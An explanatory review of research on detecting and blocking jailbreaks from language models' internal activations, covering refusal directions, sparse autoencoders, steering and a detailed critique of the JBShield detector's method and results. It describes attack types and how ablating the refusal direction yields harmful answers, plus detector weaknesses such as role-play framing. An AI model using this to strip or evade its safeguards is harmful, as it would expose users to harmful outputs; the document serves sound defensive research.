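# Detecting and blocking jailbreaks from a language model's internal features

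## Refusal, jailbreaks and internal features

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a chat model may refuse to help with a burglary, but provide the help when the same request is set inside a role-play with the model as a character in a crime story. Somewhere in the model's processing, the added role-play text turns a refusal into an answer.

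Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests after the models have learned to predict text. This training works well on plainly worded requests but much less well on altered ones. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, list role-play, encoding, translation and automatically optimised text among the common alterations. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, divide attacks more simply into wrapper attacks, which keep the request word for word inside other text, and rewriting attacks, which rephrase it.

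Researchers can detect jailbreaks by inspecting the text of the prompt or the reply, for instance with a second model, or by inspecting the numbers a model computes while it processes the prompt. In the second approach, they look for a pattern in these numbers that appears with jailbreak prompts, and use it to flag the prompt or to push the model back towards refusal. This requires access to the model's internals, so the experiments mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models tested are also mostly small.

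### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from the token itself and those before it. The second comes from a small network, the MLP, that works on each token separately. If h_i^(l) is the vector of token i at the start of layer l, then

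h̃_i^(l) = h_i^(l) + Attn(h_1^(l), …, h_i^(l))

h_i^(l+1) = h̃_i^(l) + MLP(h̃_i^(l))

The vector h_i^(l) is the activation of token i at layer l. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the entire prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from this position. For these reasons, *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) and many other studies use the last token's activation to represent the whole prompt.

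In a chat model, the last token before the reply usually belongs to the chat template, a fixed set of markers that closes the user's message and opens the model's turn. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, read the activation at this token and call it the model's "decision state". They note that features at that position reflect the model's commitment to a response and may miss information about the request present at earlier tokens. An activation used to summarize the prompt therefore partly reflects the upcoming reply, and a detector built on it may pick up either.

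### Directions and linear probes

To find a direction for some property, a researcher collects two groups of prompts, A with the property and B without it, and subtracts the mean activation of one from that of the other:

r = (1/|A|) Σ_{p in A} h(p) − (1/|B|) Σ_{p in B} h(p)

All activations come from the same layer and token position. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂, and the product r̂ᵀh then gives a score for any new prompt, with high scores meaning that its activation lies towards group A. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the model represents the property along a straight line in activation space. The vector r also captures any other average difference between the two groups. If the harmful prompts are shorter than the harmless ones, for example, r will partly reflect prompt length as well as harmfulness.

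A linear probe has the same form but is trained. The researcher fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that wᵀh + b is positive for examples with one label and negative for the rest. An accurate probe proves that the label can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses that information when it replies.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods need labelled groups at the outset, and can only find properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h of d numbers as a much longer list z of F numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

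z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned by training the network to keep ĥ close to h with few active entries. The function σ sets most entries to zero. The smallest SAE that Assogba and colleagues use has about 65,000 coordinates. SAEs use so many because a model may pack many concepts into each dimension of its activations, in which case the concepts can be separated only in a larger space.

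Each coordinate of z is an SAE feature. The feature's value scales the corresponding column of W_dec, and the result is added to the rebuilt activation. A feature has an input side, the texts that activate it, and an output side, the direction it adds. Labels usually describe the input side.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label SAE features at scale. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave the language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths noted, and it wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common. To score the description, they tested whether a language model could use it to tell new excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts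 that do not. Descriptions written only from the strongest activations tended to be too narrow, while those written from evenly spaced levels of activation were sometimes too vague to mean anything.

Such a label is based on a correlation with inputs and can miss what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business competition and makes the model write about war when amplified. Both facts are needed to understand its role, which is to promote phrases such as "trade war". In one of the paper's tests, a judge model read a feature's description and had to pick, from three sets of generated text, the set produced with that feature amplified. For one group of SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating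 texts and 57% with labels based on the words that the feature's direction promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best.

A newer approach treats a feature's label as a hypothesis to test. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent propose competing explanations and test them on prompts written for the purpose. This produced better labels than writing them in a single pass. Still, an SAE feature labeled "harmful request" usually got that label because it is active on harmful requests, and its effect on refusal remains to be tested.

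### Three kinds of intervention

Testing an effect means changing the activations while the model runs and watching the output.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Steering has no effect if α is too small, and a value that is too large pushes the activations so far from their normal range that the output becomes nonsense.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution to an activation. For a direction, this means subtracting the activation's component along it: h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh). For an SAE feature, it means setting the feature's coordinate of z to zero and decoding the result back into an activation.

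Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, such as a jailbreak, while replacing some of its activations with those from another, such as the plain version of the same request. If the output moves towards what the other prompt produces, the replaced activations carry at least part of the difference between the two prompts.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) treat steering and ablation as complementary tests in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it. If ablating the direction suppresses the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction is necessary. A direction that passes both tests is said to mediate the behaviour, meaning that it carries the prompt's effect through to the reply.

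### The refusal direction

The best-known direction of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They then tested the resulting vectors on separate prompts and chose one per model. Ablating the vector had to stop refusals of harmful requests, adding it had to cause refusals of harmless ones, and the model's other behaviour had to change as little as possible.

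Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. When the direction was ablated at all layers and tokens, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction otherwise did little damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

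Arditi and colleagues also measured how a jailbreak changes activations along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. Normally, the last-token activations for harmful requests lined up closely with this direction. An automatically optimised suffix that defeated refusal reduced the similarity to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They tested only one suffix on one model and present the result as preliminary.

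Two details in the same paper already suggested that a single direction might not fully explain refusal. First, with the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. Written instructions could evidently still produce refusals without the direction. Second, the name "refusal direction" describes the effect of intervening on the vector, and the authors concede that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Later work strengthened this doubt by finding that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately.

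Later studies qualify the claim in different ways. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found evidence that more than one direction can control refusal. They used gradient descent to optimize vectors directly for controlling refusal without changing responses to harmless prompts. This produced cones of such directions, meaning sets of perpendicular vectors whose positive combinations also control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added. They also found several directions that are independent, in the sense that ablating one leaves the expression of the others unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of these together suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did.

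Joad and colleagues tested whether refusals for different reasons share a direction. They built 11 sets of prompts that a model either should decline or declines by mistake, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer, and computed a direction for each set. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular), but steering along any of them had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most models refused almost everything, which would make any set of directions look alike. The better evidence that the directions have similar effects is that the trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless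 prompts stayed similar at weaker settings, although some of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

The differences between categories were much clearer under ablation. Joad and colleagues removed one category's direction at a time and measured the share of previously refused prompts, drawn from all categories, that the model stopped refusing. That share was below 25% in 27 of 33 cases (11 directions in each of three models). Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised it to between 69.5% and 87.1%. The categories do seem to share a component, but prompts from a single category do not isolate it well.

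The newest test, by Wang and colleagues, separates refusals that come from safety training from refusals the model gives because an instruction tells it to refuse everything. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough to produce and suppress the first kind, and extra dimensions added little. Even five dimensions were not enough for the second kind. Ablation left Llama's refusals in place, and in Qwen it changed them but made the text incoherent. The researchers derived the safety directions from prompts alone and the general ones from prompts with replies attached, so the difference in method may explain some of the contrast. It does not affect their other finding, that ablating the safety directions barely reduced the refusals made on instruction. Since jailbreaks work by defeating safety refusals, a single direction is still a workable way to address them, at least in models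 of this size.

### Detecting, mitigating and keeping score

A defence can use a feature to detect jailbreaks or to mitigate them. Detection assigns a label or score to a prompt, which the system may then block, log or send to a human reviewer. Mitigation changes what the model generates, usually by steering it towards refusal. Some systems do both. JBShield, for example, has a separate component for each. According to Assogba and colleagues, a mitigation should be effective, including against types of attack absent from the data used to build it, and specific, meaning that it leaves ordinary use of the model intact.

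The standard measure for mitigation is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that obtain a harmful answer. Researchers generally use a classifier model to decide which answers count as harmful, or search the reply for stock phrases of apology, which is cruder because a reply can lack an apology and still be useless to an attacker. A defense can also easily reach a low rate by breaking the model, since gibberish doesn't help an attacker. The rate therefore means little without a measure of how well the model performs harmless tasks.

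For detectors, papers more often report an F1 score or an AUROC. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, with recall, the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It depends on the threshold score above which the detector flags a prompt. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every jailbreak scores higher than every harmless prompt.

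For example, a detector might score four jailbreak prompts at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless prompts at 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags three of the jailbreaks and two of the harmless prompts, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. The jailbreak has the higher score in 16 of the 20 pairs of one jailbreak and one harmless prompt, so AUROC is 0.80. If the undefended model answers every jailbreak except the one that scored 0.8, its attack success rate is 75%. Refusing all flagged prompts lowers that rate to 25%, but also means refusing two of the five harmless prompts.

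If the test set had 500 harmless prompts instead of five, with scores in the same proportions, the detector's recall and AUROC would stay the same. But it would flag 200 harmless prompts along with the three jailbreaks, so precision would drop to about 1.5% and F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.03. Test sets tend to have roughly equal numbers of jailbreak and harmless prompts, but a deployed system is more likely to receive a mixture like the one with 500 harmless prompts than the one with five.

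## How JBShield detects and blocks jailbreaks with two directions

JBShield, which Zhang, Zhai and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, checks each prompt against two directions. The first, the toxic concept, separates harmful prompts from benign ones, much like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. The second, the jailbreak concept, separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful prompts. The design is based on the theory that a jailbreak prompt still triggers the model's signal for harm, but its wrapper or rewording adds a second signal that pushes the model to comply.

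If the theory is right, a jailbreak prompt should score high on both the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept. A plain harmful request should score high only on the toxic concept, and a harmless request set inside a role-play should score high only on the jailbreak concept. JBShield's detection component therefore flags a prompt only when both scores pass a threshold. Its mitigation component then strengthens the toxic concept in the model's activations and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model itself writes a safe reply.

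### Finding the two directions

Zhang and colleagues calibrate JBShield against one type of attack using 30 benign prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreak prompts of that type. The benign prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones come from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, two sets of requests that a model should refuse. For each prompt, they record the last token's activation h at every layer.

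Ideally, each harmful prompt would have a benign partner that differs from it only in being harmless. Such pairs are hard to find in real data, so the researchers pair the prompts at random and subtract one activation from the other:

d_i = h(harmful_i) − h(benign_i)

They stack the 30 differences as the rows of a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions along which the rows of a matrix are largest. They keep only the top direction, which is the unit vector v that maximises

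Σ_i (d_iᵀv)²

This vector, v_t, is the toxic concept. The same procedure with jailbreak prompts minus harmful prompts gives v_j, the jailbreak concept.

Random pairing doesn't affect the average of the differences d_i, which is always the mean harmful activation minus the mean benign activation. If m is this average and C is the covariance of the differences around it, then v_t is the top eigenvector of m mᵀ + C. When m is large compared with the scatter, v_t points in nearly the same direction as m, but with more scatter it points mainly along the direction in which the differences vary most.

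An example with two pairs shows how the top direction can depart from the mean difference. If the differences are (4, 1) and (4, −1), their mean is (4, 0) and the top direction is (1, 0), as it should be. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their mean is (1, 0), but the top direction is (0, 1), at right angles to it. Harmful requests vary a lot in topic and wording, so the second case could happen in practice, especially at layers that separate the two groups poorly. The SVD also doesn't determine the sign of v, because v and −v give the same sum. For the later steps to work, v_t has to point from benign to harmful, and v_j from harmful to jailbreak.

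The quality of the directions thus depends on the layer. To choose one for the toxic concept, Zhang and colleagues compute the average cosine similarity between paired harmful and benign activations at each layer l:

S^l = (1/N) Σ_i cos(h^l(harmful_i), h^l(benign_i))

JBShield picks the layer l_t where harmful and benign prompts have the lowest average similarity, on the grounds that the model distinguishes them most sharply there. It chooses a layer l_j for the jailbreak concept in the same way, using jailbreak and harmful prompts. This rule doesn't account for how similar the prompts within each group are. A layer where all activations point in widely different directions would also have a low average, even if no single direction separated harmful from benign prompts.

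Because v_j and l_j come from one type of attack, each type has its own pair. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that this assumes the defender knows which type of attack a prompt belongs to. A defender who doesn't know could run a separate detector for every type, but each additional detector would add another chance of flagging a benign prompt by mistake.

### Scoring a prompt with two cosines

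For a new prompt x, JBShield takes the activation at layer l_t and subtracts the mean activation of the benign calibration prompts. It then applies the SVD again, this time to a matrix whose only row is this difference, and compares the resulting direction with v_t. But a matrix with a single row d contains only one direction, d itself, so the SVD just divides d by its length. Derya and Sunar write the step in this simpler form. Cosine similarity ignores length anyway, so the toxic score is

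s_t = cos(h_x − h̄_benign, v_t)

where h̄_benign is the mean benign activation. The jailbreak score works the same way at layer l_j, with the mean harmful activation as the starting point:

s_j = cos(h_x − h̄_harmful, v_j)

Detection therefore amounts to two cosines and two thresholds. JBShield flags x as a jailbreak if s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j.

To set T_t, Zhang and colleagues score the harmful and benign calibration prompts and choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For example, a threshold that catches 28 of the 30 harmful prompts and 3 of the 30 benign ones has J = 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83. They set T_j the same way, using jailbreak and harmful prompts. Youden's J weights the two rates equally, which is questionable for a system that receives far more benign prompts than jailbreaks. The same calibration prompts also determine both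 the directions and the thresholds, so they are likely to look better separated than new prompts will be.

An invented example with two coordinates, harm and wrapper, shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose benign prompts have a mean activation of (0, 0), harmful prompts (4, 0) and jailbreak prompts (3, 4). Prompts of each kind lie close to their mean, and both concepts use the same layer. Then v_t = (1, 0). The vector from the harmful mean to the jailbreak mean is (−1, 4), so v_j = (−1, 4)/√17, or about (−0.24, 0.97). Both thresholds are 0.5.

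A jailbreak prompt at (3, 4) differs from the benign mean by (3, 4), a vector of length 5, so its toxic score is 3/5 = 0.6. It differs from the harmful mean by (−1, 4), which lies along v_j, so its jailbreak score is 1. The table compares this prompt with two benign prompts.

| Prompt | Position | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a wrapper | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 1.00 | Flagged |
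| Benign request in a wrapper | (0.5, 4) | 0.12 | 0.89 | Not flagged |
| Ordinary benign request | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.89 | 0.27 | Not flagged |

A detector that used only the jailbreak direction would wrongly flag a benign request in a jailbreak wrapper, because the prompt has a high jailbreak score. JBShield also requires a high toxic score, so it doesn't flag the prompt.

The ordinary request has a higher toxic score than the real jailbreak, although it differs only slightly from the benign mean along the harm axis. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a difference, and most of this prompt's small difference happens to point towards harm. The jailbreak condition prevents a mistake here because the prompt's jailbreak score is only 0.27. Relative to the harmful mean, the prompt lies at (−3.8, 0.1), back towards the benign prompts. A score that kept the length, such as v_tᵀ(h_x − h̄_benign),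 would avoid this problem by giving the ordinary request 0.2 and the jailbreak 3.

In the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral-7B's activations, a benign prompt is much less likely to point towards harm by accident than in two dimensions. A difference in a random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with v_t, although actual cosines can be larger because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions.

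The jailbreak score also does not depend on length. A plain harmful request at (4, 0.3) has almost no wrapper, but its small difference from the harmful mean points along the wrapper axis. It scores 0.997 on the toxic concept and 0.97 on the jailbreak concept, so JBShield would flag it as a jailbreak. This mistake does little harm, since the model should refuse the request anyway. It would not show up in the main detection tests, because they contain only benign prompts and jailbreaks.

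Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler detector that compares a prompt's activation directly with the mean activations of benign and harmful prompts. Its average F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.94 for JBShield. On the optimised suffixes described below, its F1 was close to zero for four of the five models. Much of JBShield's performance therefore comes from subtracting a reference mean and measuring the remainder along a chosen direction.

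### Reading the directions as words

The claim that models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts rests mainly on words that Zhang and colleagues derive from the directions. They multiply a direction by the model's output embedding matrix, which normally turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and list the highest-scoring tokens, leaving out unreadable characters. The list describes the direction's effect on the model's output, assuming the direction reaches the end of the model unchanged.

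For this analysis, the JBShield paper computes the toxic concept in two ways. One compares plain harmful prompts with benign prompts, and the other compares jailbreak prompts with benign prompts, separately for each type of attack. If both versions produced similar words, this would suggest that the model represents the harm in a jailbreak the same way it represents the harm in a plain request.

In Mistral-7B, the direction from plain harmful prompts gave the words "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". The table shows some of the top words from the nine types of attack at the same layer.

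| Type of attack | Toxic concept (jailbreak minus benign) | Jailbreak concept (jailbreak minus harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts shared online | understood, received, hell | understood, Hello, received |
| Suffix optimised with gradients | caution, warning, disclaimer | CHANT, Subject, plaat |
| Template with a suffix found by random search | sure, sorry, assured | sure, mystery, CHANT |
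| Role-play template improved by a genetic algorithm | character, persona, caution | character, protagon, persona |
| Prompt refined by a second model | caution, warning, disclaimer | yes, sure, Subject |
| Request split up and reassembled | caution, sorry, unfortunately | sure, response |
| Indirect clues | bekan, implement, pdata | bekan, occas, CHANT |
| Translation into a low-resource language | translate, sorry, Translation | CHANT, translate, IMIT |
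| Encoded text | decode, base, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received |

Only four of the nine toxic directions have "caution" among their top words. Three more have an apology, such as "sorry" or "unfortunately". The remaining two, from hand-written prompts and indirect clues, show no clear sign of harm or refusal. The jailbreak directions are just as mixed. Words of agreement such as "sure" and "yes" fit the idea that these directions encourage compliance. But "decode", "translate" and "persona" describe the form of the attack, and several other strings have no obvious meaning.

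Some of this results from how the researchers defined the toxic concept. A jailbreak prompt differs from a benign prompt in its wrapper as well as its harmfulness. In the two-coordinate example, the difference between the jailbreak and benign means is (3, 4), so the wrapper component is larger than the harm component. It is therefore unsurprising that "persona" appears in both columns for role-play templates and "decode" in both for encoded text. Such words can't be evidence that the model detected the harm, though they don't prove that it failed to.

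The apologies are ambiguous too, because the last token's activation partly reflects the upcoming reply and many refusals begin with "sorry". In Llama-2-7B, even plain harmful prompts gave "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", which look more like the start of a refusal than a judgement about harm. Many of the jailbreak prompts may have failed. For most attacks, the dataset contains one jailbreak for every harmful request, which suggests that the researchers did not filter out failed attempts. In a separate test, prompts refined by a second model succeeded only 30% of the time on an undefended Llama-2-7B, and the toxic direction for this attack again gave "Sorry" and "cannot". Those words may come from prompts that the model was going to refuse.

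The clearest support comes from Llama-3-8B, where hand-written prompts, role-play templates and prompts refined by a second model all produced "Illegal", "legality" and "unethical", which name a problem with the request. But translated prompts produced only fragments such as "Ng" and "Uk", and encoded prompts produced "base" and "decoding". Together, the word lists make it plausible that these models detect the harm in some jailbreaks, particularly those that leave the request in readable English, but they don't establish this for every type.

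### Steering the model back to refusal

A system that has flagged a jailbreak could simply return a fixed refusal. Zhang and colleagues prefer to change the activations and let the model reply, so that the answer can address the particular request. The mitigation component makes one change at each of the two chosen layers:

h′ = h + δ_t v_t at layer l_t

h′ = h − δ_j v_j at layer l_j

JBShield strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept in the activations of all tokens. The scales of these changes, δ_t and δ_j, stay constant while the model generates its reply.

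The calibration prompts determine the scales. To find δ_t, the researchers project the harmful and benign activations onto v_t and subtract the average benign projection from the average harmful one:

δ_t = mean(v_tᵀh over harmful prompts) − mean(v_tᵀh over benign prompts)

The scale δ_j is the corresponding difference between jailbreak and harmful prompts along v_j. Each change is therefore as large as the typical gap between the two groups, so the defender doesn't have to search for a suitable strength.

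In the two-coordinate example, δ_t is 4 and δ_j is √17, or about 4.1. Subtracting δ_j v_j from the jailbreak prompt at (3, 4) moves it to (4, 0), the mean of the plain harmful prompts. Adding δ_t v_t then moves it to (8, 0), twice as far along the harm axis as a typical harmful prompt. If the model refuses prompts near (4, 0), removing the wrapper's contribution should be enough to trigger a refusal, and the second step adds a margin. In a real model, JBShield makes the two changes at different layers and the model continues to process the activations afterwards, so the outcome is less predictable.

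If JBShield wrongly flagged the benign request at (0.5, 4) and made both changes, the request would end up at (5.5, 0), beyond the harmful mean, and the model would probably refuse it.

The two papers describe the trigger for these changes differently. Zhang and colleagues write that the mitigation starts once JBShield has detected a jailbreak, which requires both scores to pass. In Derya and Sunar's description, each change depends only on its own score. The benign request at (0.5, 4) would then lose its wrapper component but gain no harm, landing at (1.5, 0), still closer to the benign mean than to the harmful one. Plain harmful requests would also get an extra push towards refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested this push by using only the toxic half of the system on plain harmful requests. Without a defence, Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 30% of the AdvBench requests and 10% of the HEx-PHI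 requests. Strengthening the toxic concept reduced both figures to zero. The other four models had little room to improve, since they already refused at least 93% of these requests.

### How well detection works

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all released between July 2023 and April 2024. Their dataset has 850 benign prompts, 850 harmful prompts and 32,600 jailbreaks covering the nine types of attack. They took the hand-written jailbreaks from a public collection and generated the rest. For each combination of model and attack, they calibrated JBShield on 30 prompts per class and tested it on other prompts.

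Across the 45 combinations, JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95 and an average F1 of 0.94. The best of the five competing detectors, Llama Guard, had an accuracy of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.75. The comparison favours JBShield, which was given 30 examples of each attack before being tested on it, while Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful content of any kind.

Some of the paper's accuracy figures make sense only if "accuracy" means recall. The paper describes test sets with equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts, on which a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.5. Yet several competing detectors have an accuracy and an F1 of 0.00. JBShield's own accuracy of 0.77 and F1 of 0.86 on one attack against Llama-3-8B also could not both come from a balanced test under the usual definition of accuracy.

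If the headline 0.95 is recall, an F1 of 0.94 implies a precision of about 0.93 and, on balanced test sets, a false positive rate of roughly 7%. These estimates are rough because they treat averages as if they came from a single test. At these rates, if one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, only about one in eight flagged prompts would be a jailbreak.

JBShield detected some attacks better than others. It detected encoded text well on every model, with F1 scores from 0.93 to 1.00. For hand-written prompts, its F1 score was 0.83 on Vicuna-7B and 0.86 on Mistral-7B. For requests that were split up and reassembled, it scored 0.80 on Mistral-7B, lower than Llama Guard's 0.91.

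Detection also depended on the size of the calibration set, but a larger set didn't always help. For prompts refined by a second model, F1 on Mistral-7B rose from 0.18 with 10 calibration prompts per class to 0.86 with 30. For hand-written prompts, it fell from 0.90 with 10 to 0.84 with 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, but more data usually reduces overfitting. It may be more likely that hand-written prompts vary too much for one direction to represent well.

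Others got consistent results when they ran the original code, and USENIX awarded the paper its badge for reproduced results. In an appendix for the reviewers, Zhang and colleagues warn that the numbers vary with the random choice of calibration prompts but report that the overall pattern is stable.

Tests on unfamiliar prompts better show how JBShield would work in practice. On Mistral-7B, the researchers calibrated the detector on one type of attack and tested it on another. In most cases, accuracy stayed above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86. The detector scored above 0.90 on role-play templates, translations and encoded text, whichever attack it was calibrated on.

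The exception was the attack that uses indirect clues, for which accuracy was about 0.75 and F1 below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this attack activates the toxic concept to a different degree from the others, which leads to more false positives. The makeup of the test set probably also contributed to the low F1. A balanced test set could not produce both figures, under either meaning of accuracy, so the test must have contained far more benign prompts than jailbreaks. The dataset has only 50 prompts of this type, compared with 520 or 850 for each of the others. With so few jailbreaks, even a moderate false positive rate would make precision low.

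Zhang and colleagues also tested the reason for using two directions. They replaced the harmful request in each of 850 jailbreaks built from role-play templates with a benign one. If the two concepts measure what their names suggest, these prompts should activate the jailbreak concept but not the toxic concept, and JBShield should let them through. It let through 97% of them on Llama-2-7B, 94% on Llama-3-8B and 91% on Vicuna-7B, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.

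On these two models, the detector treated about four in five harmless requests as jailbreaks, which Zhang and colleagues call a slight decline in performance. The result also undermines the claim that a high toxic score shows these models detected harm. If a benign request inside a role-play template gets a high toxic score, a harmful request in the same template may get one because of the template.

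JBShield did much better on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It wrongly flagged 6% of them on Mistral-7B, 4% on Vicuna-7B and none on the other three models. These prompts look toxic but have no jailbreak wrapper, so the jailbreak condition can clear them.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) later tested JBShield on prompts that vary both the request and its framing. GPT-4.1 wrote each request in several framings and used each framing for several requests. The resulting 6,269 prompts include benign requests in the same sort of fictional or professional setting as harmful ones. JBShield's accuracy across eight models ranged from 0.59 on Qwen2-0.5B to 0.75 on Llama-3-8B. The eight included three Qwen models that the original paper had not covered.

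Farzam and colleagues developed a rival detector, so they had an interest in a test on which JBShield would do poorly. The test is still reasonable, because people often use fiction and role-play for harmless purposes. Farzam and colleagues' own method reached 0.74 to 0.94 on the same prompts when it could select its layer. They also list accuracies of 0.77 to 0.91 for JBShield on the jailbreaks from which they built their collection. For the five models in both papers, these scores are identical to ones in the JBShield paper, so they are probably not new measurements.

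### How well mitigation works

To measure mitigation, Zhang and colleagues used 50 jailbreak prompts per attack. They took the prompts from their dataset for attacks that do not depend on the target model, such as translation. They ran the other attacks afresh against the defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful, except for replies to translated and encoded prompts, which the researchers checked by hand.

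The paper reports that the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%, although the 45 individual results average 2.6%. When the researchers removed one half of the mitigation at a time, the average success rate was 12% without the step that strengthens the toxic concept and 13% without the step that weakens the jailbreak concept. The table gives each model's average over the nine attacks.

| Model | No defence | Full mitigation | Without strengthening the toxic concept | Without weakening the jailbreak concept |
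|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | 69% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64% | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Mistral-7B was clearly the hardest model to protect. With the full mitigation, suffixes optimised with gradients still succeeded 36% of the time and hand-written prompts 24%. The 0% rates for the other models are encouraging, but an attack that fails 50 times out of 50 could still have a true success rate as high as about 6%. The rates for hand-written prompts are also less certain, because the classifier agreed less well with human judges on them than on most other types.

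Several competing defences worked well on some models and poorly on others. For instance, one that changes how the model selects its next token reduced the average jailbreak success rate to 2% on Vicuna-13B but only to 72% on Mistral-7B. JBShield was more consistent and had the lowest average success rate on every model.

Strengthening the toxic concept or weakening the jailbreak concept alone provides most of the reduction in attack success, at least on average. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, doing both lowers the success rate by only a few more percentage points. On Vicuna-13B, weakening the jailbreak concept matters much more than strengthening the toxic concept. Mistral-7B needs both, since the attack with indirect clues succeeded every time when either was missing and never when both were present.

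One exception is that suffixes optimised with gradients succeeded against Mistral-7B 36% of the time with the full mitigation, but only 20% with either half alone. The gap is eight prompts out of 50, so it may be chance, or the two changes may sometimes interfere with each other. Restoring refusal by pushing activations along a direction also does not prove that the jailbreak worked by moving them the other way.

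The mitigation seems to do little damage to ordinary use. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, scores fell by less than 2%, and the average processing time per prompt hardly changed. But the steering switches on only when the detector flags a prompt, and exam questions look nothing like jailbreaks, so the small loss mostly confirms that the detector doesn't flag them. The MMLU result doesn't measure how steering affects benign prompts that trigger it, such as the role-play requests that JBShield often flagged on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.

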